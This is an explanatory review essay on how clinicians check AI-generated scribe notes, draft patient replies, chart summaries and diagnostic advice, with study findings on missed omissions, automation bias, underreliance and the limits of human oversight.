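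General practitioners interviewed for *Ambient scribe in general practice* adjusted nearly every summary their AI scribe produced. Several said it occasionally missed essential information or risk factors. One kept making his own notes because he could not rely on the scribe. This made it less convenient to use, but he could check its summaries against his notes.

Errors can remain in an AI draft after editing. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* compared AI-written and physician-written summaries of 100 hospital stays. The AI versions needed less editing to reach the study's quality standard, and senior physicians judged them at least as complete and concise. But even after editing, they perceived more invented content in the AI versions, although it was not usually severe. Editors had only three minutes for the text and ten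 for the patient's record, so they may have missed errors that a slower review would have caught.

### Are omissions harder to catch?

Many researchers think a summary or draft can steer the professional's decision through what it omits. A reader can doubt a false statement, but will notice an omission only if they know or suspect what should be there. This argument is persuasive, though measurements of what reviewers catch do not clearly support it.

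*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) gathers the published detection rates. In a 2025 experiment with drafted replies to patients, described below, physicians caught omissions and factual errors at similar rates, roughly a quarter to a third of each. In another study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4 per cent of omissions. The paper describes this figure as an optimistic upper limit. Twelve radiologists looking for words missing from reports found 61.8 per cent on average, with individual scores from 42 to 92 per cent. Their task was easier because the rest of a sentence often shows that a word is missing.

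The first comparison involved only four flawed drafts, so it cannot rule out a difference. A safer reading is that reviewers miss many errors of both kinds, and that they miss about half of the omissions even with the source open.

Clinicians also disagree about what counts as an omission. The program *OmitEHR* listed ten candidate omissions for each of 25 AI-written hospital summaries, and two clinicians judged all 250 (*OmitEHR*, 2026). At least one of them considered 141 clinically meaningful, but both agreed on only 71. Even counting only those 71, 24 of the 25 summaries had at least one meaningful omission. A summary has to leave most things out, so any published omission rate depends partly on who judges which omissions matter.

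The template that the Dubai psychiatrists used marked a topic "not done" if the clinician had not covered it. One psychiatrist learned from this that they had skipped the patient's forensic history, meaning any involvement with crime and the courts. But a template can expose gaps only under the headings it contains, so it cannot flag a fact that the patient mentioned and the model dropped if no heading calls for it.

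### Draft replies to patients

Many American health systems now use language models to draft replies to patients' messages to their doctors. The doctor can edit the draft, discard it or send it as is, and sending it as is takes the least effort.

Biro and colleagues published a simulation in 2025 that tested what physicians do with bad drafts. They gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages each, with AI-drafted replies. *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, in Medical Economics, describes the serious errors in four of the drafts. One had a mistake in a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

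PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that physicians missed, on average, two-thirds of the flawed drafts. Only one of the 20 physicians corrected all four, and at least 13 missed the problem in each draft. Between 35 and 45 per cent sent the flawed drafts unchanged. Only five physicians flagged the problem in a reply about a child.

At least 65 per cent of physicians missed an error and at most 45 per cent sent the draft untouched, so at least 20 per cent changed something in the draft but left the error in place. A record of edits is therefore poor evidence that a physician has checked the content. Afterwards, 90 per cent of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75 per cent thought the drafts were safe to use. The researchers suggest that the 14 good drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant.

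The simulation gave every physician a draft and did not measure their accuracy without one, so it can't show how many of these errors the drafts caused. A physician who had not kept up with the vaccination guidance might have given the same outdated advice without a draft. The misnamed drug is easier to attribute to the draft.

Clinicians appear to rewrite drafts more heavily in ordinary practice. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied 919 replies at a Dutch university hospital, where the record system made clinicians choose between the draft and a blank page. They chose the draft 58 per cent of the time. In more than half of those cases, they kept hardly any of its wording, so only about a quarter of all replies drew substantially on a draft. In one draft, the advice was to wait up to three weeks after a norovirus infection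 before sending in a stool sample. The clinician changed this to four weeks and explained what would happen if the result was high.

Other hospitals have had similar experiences. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that uptake was low in live pilots and that clinicians edited nearly every draft they used. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes a pilot in which clinicians used only 2.6 per cent of drafts with few or no changes.

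These figures make wholesale copying look much rarer than in the simulation, but the physicians in the simulation had to work through every draft, while a busy clinician can ignore one that looks useless. Clinicians keep the drafts that look right, and a reply about a stomach bug looks right to someone who has not thought of diabetes. When the Dutch clinicians kept a substantial part of a draft, the typical final message overlapped with it by 86 per cent on a word-matching score.

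Some evidence also suggests that drafts change what physicians write even when they edit them. In one experiment in the review by Hu and colleagues, which used 100 hypothetical messages from cancer patients, physicians' replies became more alike when they started from an AI draft. That could be an improvement if they converged on good advice, but about 7 per cent of the unedited drafts, written by the older model GPT-4, posed a risk of severe harm or death. Elsewhere in the review, physicians kept a draft's pleasantries and rewrote its substance, so drafts may sometimes influence only tone. Replies also tend to get longer. The Dutch clinicians' messages had a median of 54 words when they kept much of the draft and 34 when they wrote from scratch, with no significant difference in total time.

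A complete draft can also keep a professional from asking a necessary question. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports on a Dartmouth study of 146,000 patient-portal conversations, in which AI drafts often skipped follow-up questions. A physician writing to the parent of a vomiting child without a draft might ask whether the child is also very thirsty or breathing fast. If a finished paragraph about stomach viruses is already on the screen, the physician first has to realise that a question is needed.

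### Summaries of the patient's chart

Chart summaries are the clearest example of a preparatory tool, since they condense what other people have written. Ten physicians at the University of California, San Diego, tried one built into their record system and commented on 147 summaries. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, counted 71 positive comments, 46 about missing information and five about invented or wrong information. One of the five concerned a patient whose heart valve narrowing was "severe" in the specialist's note but "moderate" in the summary, a change that could delay an operation.

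The physicians could report only the omissions they noticed, so 46 is probably too low. But the tool used a March 2023 version of GPT-4 that could take in only a few thousand words, sometimes only two notes, and current models can read far more.

A model that can read longer records may still leave out important information. In a Stanford pilot of AI-drafted discharge summaries, which used the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro, epocrates reports that missing information was still the most common fault at 25 per cent, followed by factual mistakes at 20 per cent and invented content at 2 per cent. Some items were missing because the model had not recognised their importance, which a better model might do. But no model could have included the others, which concerned events after the overnight draft was written or laboratory results stored outside the notes the system could read.

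Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes the AI-drafted summaries as safe, with rare errors, and physicians reported less burnout. More than 65 per cent of the physicians believed the tool saved them time, and nearly a third estimated that it saved over 15 minutes per summary, but TechTarget reports that the researchers measured no significant saving. Physicians who misjudge how a draft affects their time may also misjudge how it affects their decisions, so asking them whether a summary influenced them will not be enough to establish whether it did.

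Better evidence would come from giving only some physicians a summary and comparing what they do with what the others do. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that came fairly close to this. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure, using either the ordinary record or the record plus an AI summary with references to the original notes. Physicians with a summary relied on it alone for 69.5 per cent of the questions, although they could also open the full record. Their accuracy was 88.0 per cent when they used the summary and 86.4 per cent when they went to the record, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

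This is reassuring about the quality of those summaries, but less so about omissions, because the physicians knew from the questions what to look for. When asked about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common group of heart drugs, they relied on the summary alone only 27.6 per cent of the time, compared with 82.7 per cent for past heart procedures. A physician who is asked about a drug and finds nothing in the summary has an obvious reason to open the record, but on a real admission nobody supplies the questions. The experiment measured whether physicians could find facts, not which treatment they chose.

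A larger trial at UCLA randomised 284 outpatient physicians to a chart-summary tool or usual care. Its main aim, according to UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, was to measure the effect on their mental workload rather than their decisions. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review from November 2026, found less evidence about outcomes for chart summaries than for AI-written visit notes. The best available experiments show that physicians rely heavily on summaries, but not how often this changes what happens to a patient.

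### An invented example

This invented example shows how modest rates combine. Suppose an AI tool summarises the charts of 10,000 patients and leaves a critical fact out of 2 per cent of the summaries. Readers open the original record 20 per cent of the time, and when they do, they find the missing fact 80 per cent of the time.

The tool then omits a critical fact in 200 cases. Readers open the record in 40 of these and find the fact in 32. In the other 168, the physician decides without it. In symbols, the share of cases in which an omission survives is:

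omission rate × (1 − opening rate × finding rate) = 0.02 × (1 − 0.20 × 0.80) = 0.0168

Changing one number at a time shows where the losses come from.

| Change to the example | Omissions that survive, per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|
| None | 168 |
| Readers who open the record always find the fact | 160 |
| Readers open the record 40 per cent of the time | 136 |
| The tool omits a critical fact half as often | 84 |
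| Every reader opens the record | 40 |

Making readers more thorough once they open the record barely helps, because most never open it. Having everyone open it helps most, but uses up much of the time the summary was meant to save.

The calculation assumes that readers are just as likely to open the record when a fact is missing as when nothing is. They probably open it when something looks odd or incomplete, and a smooth summary may look normal and complete even when it has a gap. Readers could therefore open the record in fewer than 20 per cent of the 200 cases that matter. The calculation may also overstate how often they find the omission once they open it. At the 50.4 per cent rate that clinicians achieved with the source beside them, about 180 omissions would remain. Not all of these would cause harm, since the patient may mention the allergy or a pharmacist may catch the prescription.

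Whether 168 is a bad result depends on how often physicians would overlook a critical fact when reading the chart themselves. If they did so in 3 per cent of cases, the total would be 300 and the summary would be an improvement, but at 1 per cent it would be 100 and the summary would have made things worse.

### Compared with an ordinary handover

Defenders of these tools can fairly reply that professionals have never worked from complete and neutral information. They skim long charts, forget what patients told them and adopt a colleague's description of a case they take over. Kahl and colleagues cite evidence that clinical notes grew 60 per cent longer over a decade and that physicians spend a little over five minutes on a patient's chart, which is too little time to read everything.

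Human records also have large gaps. In a nursing study that O'Kane and colleagues cite, nurses left 50.5 per cent of the patient problems they discussed aloud, and 20.8 per cent of the interventions, out of the written record. Direct comparisons in the same review found that AI was less likely than clinicians to omit information but more likely to add irrelevant or invented details. The 3.45 per cent omission rate for AI notes looks low beside the nurses' figures, although the two studies counted different things.

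Emergency physicians already make routine use of "one-liners", single-sentence summaries of a patient's history and current problem, to support quick decisions (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026, *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*). A doctor might describe a patient whose father had a torn aorta as "anxious 58-year-old, back again with chest pain". This leaves out the family history, puts anxiety first and makes the visit sound routine. It could influence the next doctor's decision as much as any AI summary.

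A useful study would therefore compare the treatment decisions physicians make for the same patients when given an AI summary, a colleague's handover or the chart alone. Verma and colleagues had a chart-only condition but no handover, and they set the questions in advance.

Until someone runs that comparison, there are two reasons not to treat the AI summary like a colleague's handover. First, the colleague has usually met the patient and can answer questions about what the one-liner left out. Second, a tired doctor's oversights affect only the patients that doctor hands over, whereas the San Diego tool used one fixed set of instructions for every specialty and site. One of its summaries left out a woman's severe premenstrual mood disorder even though she had changed medication for it, and the physician wondered whether the model tended to omit women's symptoms. One case can't establish that,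 but if the suspicion were right, the same gap would appear in the charts of similar patients at every hospital using the tool, and a second physician reading the same summary would be no more likely to notice it.

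## How often do professionals follow wrong AI advice, and why?

An advisory tool's influence is easier to measure than a summary's, because the tool recommends a conclusion that is either right or wrong. Researchers can plant errors in the advice and count how many professionals follow the wrong advice. The published rates range from a fraction of one per cent to well over half. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted and what they compared it with.

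### Mammograms with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The system was a sham, and the researchers controlled which suggestions were wrong. The radiologists assigned each image a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide on the next step in a patient's care. The suggested category was correct for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

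| Readers | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the very experienced readers still got more than half of the wrongly labelled images wrong. Dratsch found this surprising, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). But that group had only five readers, and no patient's care depended on their answers. In *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez adds that an AI error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use.

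A bigger problem for interpretation is that nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion, so the gap of 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If these readers would have rated half of the images correctly alone, help and harm each accounted for about 30 points. If they would have rated 75 per cent correctly, nearly all of the gap was harm.

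### What would they have done without the advice?

A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did measure unaided accuracy. Nine readers searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst), with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Readers had some suspicion in more than a third of these readings even without AI, and a study with no baseline would have attributed those suspicions to the AI as well.

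AI can also mislead professionals by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with AI. The unaided readings provide a proper baseline for these omission errors, but the study was small and its test set contained an unusually high number of AI errors.

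In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family physicians in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model, all with illnesses that were hard to diagnose. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses as the physician talked. In the other 120, it ran in the background without showing the physician anything, which provided a baseline.

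The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where physicians could see it, and in 29 of those (57 per cent) the physician's first diagnosis agreed with it. Physicians would probably have made some of these errors without the assistant, because when the wrong suggestion was hidden, they still agreed with it in 19 of 47 consultations (40 per cent). Presumably the same symptoms misled both the physician and the assistant.

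Only the difference can be due to the display, and after statistical adjustment it was 17 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −3 to +37. This suggests overreliance but could be due to chance. Overall, the physicians' lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 75 per cent of consultations with the assistant, compared with 65 per cent without it. They could not look anything up in either condition, which probably made the assistant seem more helpful than it would otherwise. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

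### Seven per cent of what?

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In 38 of the 560 aided assessments, or 7 per cent, an expert whose unaided estimate had been on the correct side of a 25 per cent cut-off moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This rate is in line with the 6 to 11 per cent found in earlier medical studies.

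This is a strict measure of harm, but the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, where no such reversal could occur. The chance that an expert who is right will give way to a wrong estimate must therefore be higher than 7 per cent. However, some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI, because people often give different answers when they judge the same image twice, and no group repeated the task without AI.

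The choice of denominator matters even more when the system is rarely wrong. In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted a wrong AI prediction and lost accuracy in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2 per cent. But the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so pathologists were misled by 10 per cent of its errors. The 0.2 per cent is the better guide to how many patients such a tool would harm, while the 10 per cent is more useful for judging how well pathologists guard against its mistakes and for comparison with the mammography results, which also cover only cases with wrong advice.

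### Wrong advice from a machine or just wrong advice?

Most of these experiments do not clearly separate automation bias, the tendency to defer to machines, from a general tendency to believe what one is told. A trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, made this problem clear.

The trial took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnoses, the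 evidence given for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

Physicians who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent, and those who received flawed ones averaged 73.3 per cent. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Scores for the single most likely diagnosis fell from 90.5 to 76.1 per cent.

These averages appear to cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If scores on the other three were unaffected, the loss in the cases with errors was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the advice was probably even larger. Sánchez points out that the trial can't show whether the training helped, because everyone had received it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM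 Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial that tested a nudge as a remedy.

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that its result resembles the known effect of any inaccurate information. If they are right, the physicians did worse because they received false statements about a case, and a misleading referral letter might have had the same effect. The trial's design leaves that possibility open. According to its registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), both groups would have ChatGPT, and no group would work alone or receive the errors from a human source.

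To separate the explanations, a trial would need to give two groups of physicians the same wrong text, telling one that ChatGPT wrote it and the other that a senior colleague did. If both groups' scores fell equally, Zwaan and colleagues would be right that advice from a machine has no special effect. If scores fell further in the ChatGPT group, the extra loss would be automation bias in the narrow sense. A third group, given no advice, would be needed to show how far the errors had lowered scores below what physicians achieve on their own.

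In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was wrong for two of the X-rays. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half of the participants were told it came from an AI and half that it came from an experienced radiologist. Both the radiologists and the other physicians were far less accurate when the advice was wrong, and its stated source made no significant difference to their accuracy.

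This result favours the view of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. As with the notes in the PreA trial, however, the lack of a significant difference does not establish equivalence. The experiment also had no group without advice, and it predates the long, conversational answers that physicians now get from language models.

The reason a doctor believed wrong advice makes no difference to the patient, but it matters more to a hospital deciding how to show advice. Gaube and colleagues note that physicians typically look at a case themselves before asking a colleague, while an AI system can show them its answer first. A general habit of believing advice could therefore do more harm when the advice comes from software, even if physicians trust software no more than they trust each other.

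### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

In all of these experiments, the professionals had to spot the error without being told how the case turned out. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would correct a wrong AI if they could see the results. In two online experiments, a total of 223 physicians each decided whether to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as barely sensitive. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

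The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 per cent of treated patients and 20 per cent of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70 per cent recovered with or without the drug, so the drug was useless.

| | Drug works equally for all | Drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, of patients labelled highly sensitive | 89% | 78% |
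| Treated, of patients labelled barely sensitive | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "barely sensitive" (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

It was reasonable for the physicians to follow the label at first, since they had nothing else to go on, but it is worrying that they still followed it after seeing 60 outcomes. Their opinions of AI made no detectable difference either. In the first experiment, physicians who thought the classification was reliable did not follow it significantly more than those who had doubts.

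The label also affected what the physicians could learn. In the first experiment they treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, leaving only about three untreated, too few to judge how such patients do without the drug. A physician who acts on a wrong classification in a real clinic would collect the same lopsided evidence. But lopsided evidence can't be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment the average physician left about 19 "barely sensitive" patients untreated, saw most of them recover, and still rated the drug at 47 out of 100.

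With or without AI, people often infer that a treatment caused recovery when both are common. In these experiments, no group received labels from a human expert and none worked without labels, so the objection to the Qazi trial applies here too. Participants were self-declared doctors recruited through a survey platform, and they had no medical history or test results to consult. Vinas and colleagues suggest that physicians might have given the outcomes more weight if the instructions had described the AI as experimental.

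### Why do professionals go along with it?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why professionals follow wrong AI advice: doing so saves effort, they anchor on the first answer, they doubt their own judgement, and the advice is fluently worded. These reasons can apply together, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Professionals may accept wrong advice because checking it takes attention they could use for something else. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) traces this account to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which explained overreliance in aviation, medicine and military work by how people allocate limited attention. If so, reliance should rise when time is short. Rosbach and colleagues tested this by putting a ten-second countdown on half of the images. The experts moved further towards the AI's estimates under the countdown, but made 19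 harmful reversals both with and without it. After those reversals, their final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. These results partly support the account, but they rest on a small number of cases.

The effort saved by accepting AI advice probably also matters more when the advice is harder to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites evidence that people defer more as answers become harder to verify independently.

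*Anchoring* means giving too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Researchers who study advice often measure its pull with a ratio:

weight of advice = (final estimate − own first estimate) / (advice − own first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 20 per cent tumour cells, sees the AI's estimate of 40 per cent and settles on 30 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. In a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the experts' final estimates gave a weight of 0.44 to the AI's estimate and 0.55 to their own earlier one.

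Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as moderate anchoring, but it could equally be good sense. Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is usually more accurate than relying on either one, and they cite a weight of about 0.5 as rational. The experts also moved towards the AI's poor estimates, though less than towards its good ones, which is stronger evidence of anchoring. But all of the experts had made their own estimates weeks before they saw the AI's, and a proper test would vary which came first.

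The evidence linking self-doubt to reliance on AI is only correlational. In the mammography experiment, the inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, and AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that they were also less confident in their own ratings. The pathology experts tended to rely less on the AI if they had practiced longer or were more confident when working alone. None of these studies changed participants' confidence to test whether that affected their reliance. Gaube and colleagues found that none of the personal characteristics they measured predicted who would follow wrong advice. Beginners may also be right to defer more, since they are more often wrong.

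The newest and least tested explanation is that a language model's confident, well-organised prose makes its conclusions seem better supported than they are. Sánchez found no study that had tested this directly. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that the format of a model's advice had a large effect on physicians' accuracy, but this doesn't show whether fluent prose makes an error more persuasive. To test that, researchers would have to give physicians the same wrong diagnosis as a bare label, in cautious prose and in confident prose.

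Wrong AI advice can mislead professionals even when it isn't fluent. The radiologists in the mammography experiment saw a suggested category and a heat map, with no supporting argument. Adding an explanation does not reliably protect people either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

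### Rejecting correct advice

Professionals can also trust a system too little, which is called underreliance. It gets less attention than automation bias, perhaps because when a doctor ignores a correct suggestion, people see the mistake as human error rather than a problem with the AI.

The pathology experts rarely switched to the AI's side of the 25 per cent cut-off, whether its advice was right or wrong. They did so in 67 of 560 assessments, and in 29 of those they corrected an error of their own. In the Madrid simulation, the assistant displayed a correct main suggestion in 89 consultations, and physicians gave it as their first diagnosis in 73. In the other 16 (18 per cent), they put another diagnosis first, although some may have listed the correct one second or third. In another 73 consultations, the correct suggestion was hidden, and physicians reached it themselves in 47 (64 per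 cent).

Underreliance might also explain the results of a trial that Sánchez reviews. Fifty physicians scored a median of 76 per cent on difficult written cases with access to GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The researchers suggested that physicians had dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression, but they also suggested poor prompting as a cause, and they tested neither explanation.

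Doctors' own accounts suggest they would be cautious when an AI contradicts them. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (2026) surveyed 61 British consultant cardiologists on what they would do in that situation. On average, they wanted to be 65 to 69 per cent confident in their own diagnosis before disregarding the AI. Most said they would keep to their judgement while ordering another test, rechecking the data or asking a colleague. These answers are sensible, but doctors may not act as they say they would in a survey. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment rated advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but followed it just as much.

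The cardiology study also shows why underreliance is hard to measure in practice. Cardiologists and an AI that reads heart ultrasound scans disagreed about 113 patients in a clinical trial. The analysis compared their opinions without establishing who was right, so it can't show whether cardiologists who overruled the AI prevented errors or made them.

### When does imperfect advice help?

Whether an advisory tool improves decisions depends on both kinds of failure. Suppose that professionals are right with probability *a* when the advice is right, *b* when it is wrong, and *u* when they have no advice. If the system is right in a share *p* of cases, their accuracy with it is

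p × a + (1 − p) × b

The advice helps when this is greater than u. Rearranging gives the break-even point:

p > (u − b) / (a − b)

If professionals are right 80 per cent of the time alone, 95 per cent with right advice and 45 per cent with wrong advice, then advice improves their accuracy only if the system is right in more than 70 per cent of cases, since (0.80 − 0.45) / (0.95 − 0.45) = 0.70. Their accuracy rises to 90 per cent with a system that is right in 90 per cent of cases, and falls to 75 per cent with one that is right in 60 per cent.

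The threshold is lower than the professionals' own accuracy. A system somewhat less accurate than they are can still help them because they overrule some of its errors and accept most of its correct answers. Changing one number at a time shows how much the threshold depends on those two abilities.

| Change to the example | The system must be right in more than |
|---|---|
| None | 70% of cases |
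| Professionals resist wrong advice better (b = 0.60) | 57% |
| Professionals reject more correct advice (a = 0.85) | 88% |
| Professionals are better unaided (u = 0.90) | 90% |
| Professionals are weaker unaided (u = 0.60) | 30% |

Overreliance lowers b and underreliance lowers a, and both raise the threshold. Teaching professionals to be suspicious of all advice could therefore backfire, because it may raise b but lower a.

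The mammography experiment did not measure the readers' accuracy without AI, so it can't show whether the fake AI helped or harmed them overall. Its suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 test images. Inexperienced readers were correct on 79.7 per cent of those images and 19.8 per cent of the other 12, so the formula gives an overall accuracy of about 62 per cent (0.70 × 79.7 + 0.30 × 19.8). The fake AI made them worse if they would have scored higher than that alone, and helped them if they would have scored lower.

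Counting only the first diagnosis, the published figures from the Madrid simulation imply that a was 82 per cent, b was 12 per cent and u was 51 per cent, which puts the threshold at 56 per cent. The visible suggestion was right in 64 per cent of consultations, so it should have helped a little. The physicians' first diagnosis was correct in 56 per cent of consultations with the assistant and 51 per cent without it, although this gap could be due to chance.

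The formula uses a single figure for physicians' unaided accuracy, which is a weakness because their accuracy varied with the assistant's. In the same data, physicians working without seeing the assistant's suggestion were right in 64 per cent of the consultations where it was right, but in only 30 per cent of those where it was wrong. The cases the assistant got wrong were mostly hard for the physicians too, so there were fewer correct diagnoses for bad advice to change. Allowing for this lowers the threshold from 56 to about 51 per cent.

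Difficulty also seemed to affect how much the assistant helped. It raised the chance of including the right diagnosis by 44 percentage points in the hardest quarter of the Madrid cases and lowered it by 8 points in the easiest quarter. Cusacovich and colleagues treat this as exploratory, and the pattern is probably exaggerated, because they used the unaided results both to rank the cases by difficulty and to measure the benefit. But *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found something similar. Lists of diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased output removed much of the benefit.

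The formula also counts every error equally, although missing a torn aorta is far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. And it holds a and b constant as the system improves. A radiologist whose AI is wrong three times in ten has regular reminders to check it, while one whose AI is wrong once in 500 cases may go months without finding a mistake. If vigilance fades as a result, b falls as p rises, and some of the gain from a better system is lost. None of these experiments varied the error rate to measure that loss.

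## What helps professionals catch AI errors?

A 20-hour course on language models did not stop the physicians in the Qazi trial from following planted errors. Most other remedies researchers have tested change how professionals receive the AI's advice. With these, physicians judge a case before seeing the AI's answer, get a warning when the advice looks doubtful, or read the AI's reasoning along with its conclusion. Hospitals can also look for errors across many cases at once, which no individual reviewer can do.

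### Judging the case first

*Cognitive forcing* means making professionals think a case through themselves, usually by having them record a judgement before they see the AI's. A physician who sees the AI's answer first may only look for reasons to agree with it. Recording a judgement first is meant to get the physician to use the AI's answer as a test of their own.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 participants who classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and 19 were residents, who still work under supervision.

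The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, a figure based on published research, but they had edited its recommendations by hand so that it got steadily worse. Each participant classified four blocks of ten recordings. The AI was right about nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block, the sound wave shown on screen also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken.

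Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half listened, gave a classification and a confidence rating, and then saw the recommendation. They could replay the recording and change their minds.

Average accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last, and judging first did not help. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The two groups' scores changed in significantly different ways over the four blocks, but individual scores varied widely. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap in the last block runs from −2 to +27 points, which is too wide to conclude that judging first did harm.

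Participants' first judgements, made without the AI's advice, did not become detectably less accurate over the four blocks. They could apparently still recognise abnormal heart sounds at the end, but gave up correct answers when the AI contradicted them. The AI was wrong every time in the last block, so every switch to its answer replaced a correct classification with a wrong one. Schlicker and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of the mismatched pictures from that of the failing AI. But participants saw the same pictures when they made their unaided judgements, so the wrong advice probably caused most of the harm.

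Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the decline without prompting. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed it. Average trust in the AI fell slightly, from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Participants who judged first also became less confident in their unaided answers, although those answers were no less accurate. They seem to have doubted themselves as much as the AI, perhaps because they had been told the AI was 96 per cent accurate.

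The experiment was a laboratory exercise with no patient to examine, and nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, but adjusting for experience and self-rated skill led to the same conclusions. A real system might also fail more subtly or only occasionally, which would be harder to notice than ten wrong answers in a row.

### What counts as successful oversight?

Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight. The first is that the human and the AI together do better than the AI alone, and the second is that they do no worse than the human alone.

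The participants did not outperform both the AI and the unaided baseline in any block. In the first block, the AI was right 90 per cent of the time, but participants using it were right only 81 per cent of the time. In the other three, they did better than the AI but worse than the unaided baseline.

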